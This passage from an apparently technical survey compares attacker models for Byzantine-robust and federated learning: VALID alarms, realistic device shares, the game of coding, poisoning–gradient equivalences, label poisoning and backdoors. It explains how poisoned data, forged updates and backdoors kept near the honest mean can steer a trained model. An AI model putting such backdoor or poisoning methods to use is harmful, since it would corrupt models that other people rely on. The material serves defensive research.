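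With a worst-case standard, the defender also doesn't have to guess motives, because the bound holds whoever or whatever sent the message. But motives still matter when choosing the assumed Byzantine weight $b$, because the number of nodes an attacker will try to compromise depends on what it hopes to gain. A model that approves bank loans will probably attract more effort than one that sorts holiday photographs.

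### Detecting an attack instead of withstanding it

Many Byzantine defences slow down training or distort its result even when nobody attacks. Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024) argue in *VALID* that this is a poor trade because attackers are absent the vast majority of the time. They add that attacking a learning process takes tremendous resources and that influencing the model may not be worth the effort.

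The proposal changes the goal but leaves the attacker as powerful as before. Byzantine nodes may send anything, and they know the network, the protocol, and everyone's data and messages so far. Honest nodes must reach the model that ordinary training would have given them when there is no attacker, but under attack each one must either end up with an acceptable model or raise an alarm and give up.

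The VALID protocol works as follows.

1. The nodes train with plain weighted averaging, and send each other their gradients as well as their models.
2. After the last round, they check that all the messages fit together. An honest node sends every neighbour the same model, and each of its models follows from the ones it received in the round before. The nodes compare short hashes instead of whole histories, and reveal the keys to the hashes only after everyone has committed to an answer.
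3. They check that the final gradients add up to about zero, as they should when the average loss is at its minimum. They also check that the mean squared size of these gradients is within an agreed limit.
4. A node that finds a discrepancy raises an alarm, and its neighbours pass the alarm on.

In the earlier ring of four, the data of A, B, C and D favour 6, 12, 18 and 36. The ring is too sparse to meet the classical conditions for tolerating one fault. VALID requires only that the honest nodes remain connected, so its guarantee holds even if D is Byzantine.

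Suppose the nodes set the limit in step 3 at 126, which is the true value when everyone is honest. D can then follow the protocol while pretending that its data favour any value from −12 to 36. The final model can be anywhere from 6 to 18 without raising an alarm, although the mean for the three honest nodes is 12. Bakshi and colleagues prove that every protocol with their goal has this weakness, because D behaves exactly like an honest node with unusual data.

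The proof requires a strongly convex loss function, which has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this, but Bakshi and colleagues used one in their experiments. Twenty nodes, arranged in two cliques joined by two links, learned to recognise handwritten digits. Without an attacker, VALID did better than UBAR and a median rule. When one node added random noise to its models, VALID's accuracy fell as the noise grew, while the other two methods were almost unaffected. VALID detected the attack, though random noise is easy to detect.

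Whether detection saves time depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a robust method makes training take 1.7 times as long, as the faster algorithm of El-Mhamdi and colleagues did at worst with similar data, and nodes repeat the run with this method after every alarm. If a fraction $p$ of runs ends in an alarm, the average training time is $1+1.7p$ times that of a normal run, ignoring the time the checks take. This is less than the 1.7 for always using the robust method if $p$ is below about 41%.

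But the frequency of attacks isn't fixed. A single Byzantine node can trigger an alarm with one inconsistent message, and because the checks come only at the end, it can waste a whole training run with almost no effort. The alarm doesn't identify which node caused it. VALID is therefore a reasonable choice if attacks are rare and somebody can investigate them, but a bad one if an attacker would be satisfied with stopping the training.

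### How much knowledge and control is realistic

Another criticism is that researchers assume attackers know and control too much. Cinà and colleagues ask for more realistic tests, in which attackers have limited knowledge of the system and control only a small share of the training data. They also write that attackers with complete knowledge don't always represent practical cases, but allow a worst-case analysis and help researchers evaluate defences.

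An attacker that knows less may not be much weaker. The attack of Baruch and colleagues, for example, needs only the data of the workers the attacker controls. Limiting how many nodes the attacker controls makes a bigger difference.

Shejwalkar and colleagues make this argument about federated learning with a central server. They note that researchers commonly assume attackers can control up to 25% of the participants, and design defences for up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

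They consider only two kinds of attacker realistic. One corrupts the data on some devices without knowing the model. The other takes control of far fewer devices, knows the current model and sends false updates. Against plain averaging, the strongest attacks they tried had these effects on accuracy:

| Data | No attack | Corrupted data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
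| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With existing robust rules, even attackers on 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Simple defences did as well as sophisticated ones. One simple defence, norm-bounding, shortens any update longer than a fixed limit. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 without attackers, it did not lower accuracy, whereas Krum lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9%.

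The evidence for using simple defences is stronger than the evidence for using none. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust, but on two of their three datasets, accuracy fell by 9 or 10 percentage points when an attacker controlled just one device in 10,000. In a system as large as Gboard, that share would still be 100,000 phones.

They also write that their results contradict the claim that one compromised participant can stop plain averaging from converging. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues concerns a Byzantine worker whose update is always part of the average, but a federated server averages updates from only a sample of devices each round. If it picks 50 per round and 0.01% of all devices are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. Honest training in later rounds can repair the damage, unless the compromised device is picked in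 the last round.

A small overall share of Byzantine nodes is less reassuring without a server. If a million nodes have ten neighbours each, and 0.1% of the nodes, chosen at random, are Byzantine, about 9,900 nodes have one Byzantine neighbour and about 45 have two. For those 45, a fifth of the incoming models come from the attacker, so $b$ is large even though very few nodes are Byzantine.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that corrupted data had no effect in collaborations between organisations such as banks and hospitals, even with plain averaging. They consider false updates unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. This is a good reason not to plan for deliberate sabotage by a partner, but a weaker reason not to plan for a software fault or an outsider who breaks into a partner's computers.

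### Attackers who want their answers accepted

Some decentralized networks pay participants for accepted work. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) argues that attackers in these networks will behave rationally, because a rejected contribution earns nothing, and that the usual worst-case assumption is overly conservative there.

Their framework began with two nodes in *Game of Coding* (2024). A sequel with the same main title, by Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024), extends it to any number of nodes, only one of which has to be honest. A data collector asks all the nodes to compute the same number. Honest answers may be wrong by up to $\Delta$ because the computation is approximate. If the largest and smallest answers differ by at most $\eta\Delta$, the collector accepts the answers and uses the midpoint of those two. Otherwise it rejects them all.

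The collector announces $\eta$ before the attacker chooses its answers, so the attacker still adapts to the defence. In *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026), which extends the game from single numbers to vectors, the attacker reads $\eta$ from a public program on a blockchain. The framework limits the attacker's motive by assuming that it wants both a large error and the collector's acceptance.

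Take one honest node and one attacker, with $\Delta=1$ and $\eta=2$. The honest node's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Attacker's answer minus the true value | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.58 |
| 2.9 | 5% | 3.71 |
| More than 3 | 0% | – |

An attacker that wants to be paid will choose something in between. Extra identities don't help it, because the midpoint depends only on the two most extreme answers. In the 2024 analysis, the attacker's best strategy is to send the same answer from all its nodes, so the framework resists Sybil attacks.

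Cryptographic proofs of correct computation also work without an honest majority or any assumption about motives. But the 2026 tutorial reports that a single server can typically handle proofs only for computations of around 100 million elementary operations, far too few for modern workloads. Such proofs are also poorly suited to the approximate arithmetic of machine learning.

A competitor who wants the project to fail would send an answer far from the others every time, and the collector would reject everything. The same applies to anyone who earns more from outside the network than from its rewards. The game also assumes that all honest nodes are estimating the same number. Nodes that train on different data send different updates even when they make no errors, so $\Delta$ would have to be large enough to cover those differences.

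### Whether poisoned data can do as much damage

Critics often suggest defending against data poisoning instead of arbitrary messages, and data poisoning does happen. Cinà and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who mislabelled photographs to corrupt Google's image search. Neither attack required control over the training software.

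The weaker attacker is not always less harmful. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study personalized federated learning, where each user has a local model and a server maintains a global one. A penalty in the loss function keeps each local model close to the global model.

Suppose that the penalty is the squared distance between each local model and the global model, so that the global model settles at the mean of the local ones. Two honest users have so much data that their models stay at 3 and 6. A third user wants the global model to be 100, so it needs a local model of 291, because (3 + 6 + 291)/3 = 100. It could bring the global model to 100 either by sending forged gradients to the server or by fabricating a large dataset that fits a model of 291 and then following the protocol exactly.

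The theorem says that an attacker can steer the global model to a target with forged gradients if and only if it can get arbitrarily close to that target with fabricated data. It requires that

- the losses are convex,
- users who supply enough honest data are sure to get the local model they want,
- and the forged gradients settle down to a fixed value over time.

The proof first shows that forged gradients that converge have the same effect as a fixed false local model. It then shows that an attacker with enough fabricated data can make the system learn almost exactly that model.

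Some systems covered by the result can still limit an attacker. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, each user pulls on the global model with the same force, however far away its own model is. In the example, the global model then settles at 6, the median of 3, 6 and 291. Forged gradients and fabricated data are still as powerful as each other, but neither can move the global model to 100.

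The equivalence doesn't cover attacks that keep changing. It also doesn't apply to a node that sends different models to different neighbours, because its setting has a server that keeps a single global model. Farhadkhani and colleagues write that this setting could extend to networks without a server, but their theorem doesn't cover such networks.

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) ask whether defending against Byzantine workers is excessive if the real threat is poisoned data. They consider ordinary training with a server, where fewer than half of the workers are corrupt and the honest workers' data differ by a limited amount. The loss function may be non-convex, as long as training can get stuck only at a minimum.

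The paper first proves that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\frac{f}{n}\zeta^2$ when $f$ workers have poisoned data. The argument resembles the earlier one about unusual data and breakdown points, except that here the corrupt workers follow the protocol on the wrong data.

The trimmed mean with momentum provably achieves an error of the same order against fully Byzantine workers. Preparing for arbitrary messages therefore worsens the best guarantee by at most a constant factor, though that factor could still matter in practice. The result concerns the average loss on honest data, so it applies to untargeted poisoning.

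### When plain averaging does better

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They study networks without a server, where the attacker can change only the labels of some nodes' data and the poisoned nodes otherwise follow the protocol. In some of these networks, plain weighted averaging works better than robust rules.

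They assume that a poisoned node's gradient is never more than a distance $A$ from the average honest gradient. Changing labels has a limited effect on the gradient in the models they analyse, so the assumption is plausible here. It would fail for arbitrary messages. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network, and $q$ the largest share among the models that any honest node combines, including its own. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest node's gradient and the honest average. After long training, the squared gradient of the honest nodes' average loss has the order of

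$$p^2A^2 \ \text{ for the weighted mean}, \qquad q^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for the best robust rules of a certain type}.$$

When the honest nodes' data differ greatly, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, so plain averaging has the advantage if $p$ is smaller than $q$. Gossip spreads a poisoned node's effect over the whole network, where honest nodes dilute it. A robust rule has to decide locally, and some honest node may have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

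The experiments used ten nodes, one of them poisoned. In a "fan" network, the honest nodes form a chain and the poisoned node is linked to all of them. Here $p$ is 1/10 and $q$ is 1/3, so the term for robust rules is about 11 times as large if $A$ and $\xi$ are equal. The weighted mean was the most accurate method when each node had different classes of images, but robust rules did better when all nodes had the same mix of data.

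In a denser network, $q$ was only 1/9. The two terms are then 0.010 and 0.012, a difference too small to mean much because the theory ignores constant factors. The weighted mean was among the best methods when the data differed greatly, but two robust rules were more accurate when the data differed only mildly.

In a third network, the poisoned node was the only link between two groups of honest nodes. He et al. exclude such networks because a Byzantine node could cut the groups off from each other. A node that only has wrong labels still averages the models it receives and passes the result on, so ignoring it does more harm than trusting it. Five robust rules lost a lot of accuracy on this network when the nodes' data differed greatly. None of the five was based on clipping, and the theoretical comparison doesn't cover ClippedGossip.

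| | Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Peng and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Server and personalized models | Server and one shared model | No server |
| What the attacker can corrupt | Its whole dataset, of any size | Its whole dataset | Its labels |
| Main conditions | Convex losses, and forged gradients that settle down | Fewer than half of the workers corrupt, and limited heterogeneity | Limited effect of wrong labels, and very different honest data |
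| Result | Poisoned data can reach the same targets as forged gradients | A Byzantine defence has the best possible order of error against poisoning | Plain averaging can do better than robust rules |

All three results can be true. In the personalized system, the attacker's complete local model is included in the global average, and with enough data the attacker can give that local model any parameter values. In Peng and colleagues' system, a poisoned node keeps averaging its model with its neighbours' models, and its wrong labels change its model by only one bounded gradient step per round.

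The 2024 result allows both a robust rule and plain averaging to be optimal against wrong labels, up to a constant factor, when there is a server. Peng and colleagues note that plain averaging then has an error of the order of $(f/n)^2A^2$. This looks smaller than the robust rule's $\frac{f}{n}\zeta^2$, but the two formulas measure heterogeneity differently. Suppose that a tenth of the honest workers have gradients that differ by 10 from everyone else's. Then $\zeta^2$, an average over all the workers, is 9, and $\xi^2$, which depends only on the most unusual ones, is 81. With a tenth of the workers corrupt and $A=\xi$, the formulas give 0.9 for the robust rule and 0.81 for plain averaging. Robust rules fall behind in sparse networks, which the 2024 result doesn't cover.

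Plain averaging is sensible only if poisoned nodes follow the protocol. A project might ensure this by controlling the training software while outside volunteers label the data. If the poisoned node on the fan could send arbitrary models, it could set every honest node's model to any value in one round.

### Harm that an average doesn't register

The guarantees described so far cover the worst possible messages, but they measure the damage as an average, which may not be what an attacker wants to affect. He and colleagues bound the gradient of the average honest loss, and the 2024 result bounds the average honest loss itself.

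Cinà and colleagues distinguish backdoors from indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, and from targeted poisoning, which makes it misclassify particular inputs. If ten of 100,000 images contain a backdoor's trigger and the model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. If none of the honest nodes' training images contains the trigger, the loss in the theorem needn't change.

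Backdoors would be impossible if the honest nodes were guaranteed to end up with exactly the model they would have trained on their own. The actual theorems allow some distance from that model, or require only a small gradient, and a neural network can meet these conditions in many ways. Baruch and colleagues exploited this by keeping backdoored models close to the honest mean, and Gensyn's backdoor left the training loss almost unchanged.

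Realistic attacker models don't automatically solve this problem. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave out targeted attacks and backdoors, so their reassuring figures provide little evidence about either. In the game of coding, a backdoor attacker might accept a very small error, because it gains from the people who later use the model.

Certified defences come closer to what users need, because they guarantee a correct prediction for an individual input as long as the number of compromised participants, or the change to the input, stays below a limit. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, two such methods were 74.2% and 64.1% accurate, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

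Most other defences depend on guesses about the trigger. In the survey by Cinà and colleagues, around fifty defences had been tested against a fixed patch on the image, but only eleven against triggers that are natural features of a scene. The survey also cites a proof that no defence can stop poisoning aimed at only a fraction of the data. Anyone worried about a particular kind of harm should therefore measure it separately, even if training had a Byzantine guarantee.

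### Which attacker to assume for which decision

The right attacker model depends on what somebody has to decide and on which limits they can enforce.

| Attacker model | Decision it can support | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sends anything, within a fixed Byzantine weight | Which aggregation rule and link weights to use in a network open to strangers | Nobody can limit the attacker's links or identities, or the main concern is a backdoor |
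| Sends anything, but honest nodes may stop and raise an alarm | Whether to train at full speed and investigate when something goes wrong | The attacker would be satisfied with stopping the training |
| Controls a small, realistic share of devices | How much to spend on defences for a large service with a trusted server | The network is sparse, so a few attackers can dominate a neighbourhood |
| Wants its answers accepted | How to set acceptance thresholds and rewards for outsourced computing | Sabotage pays better than the rewards |
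| Follows the protocol on arbitrary false data | Whether securing the training software makes robust aggregation unnecessary (often it doesn't) | Nodes can run altered software |
| Follows the protocol with wrong labels | Whether plain averaging is good enough for very different data | The attacker can also change the inputs or the messages |
| Wants a particular input or trigger to fail | Which tests a model must pass before release | The tests cover only triggers that the defender already knows |
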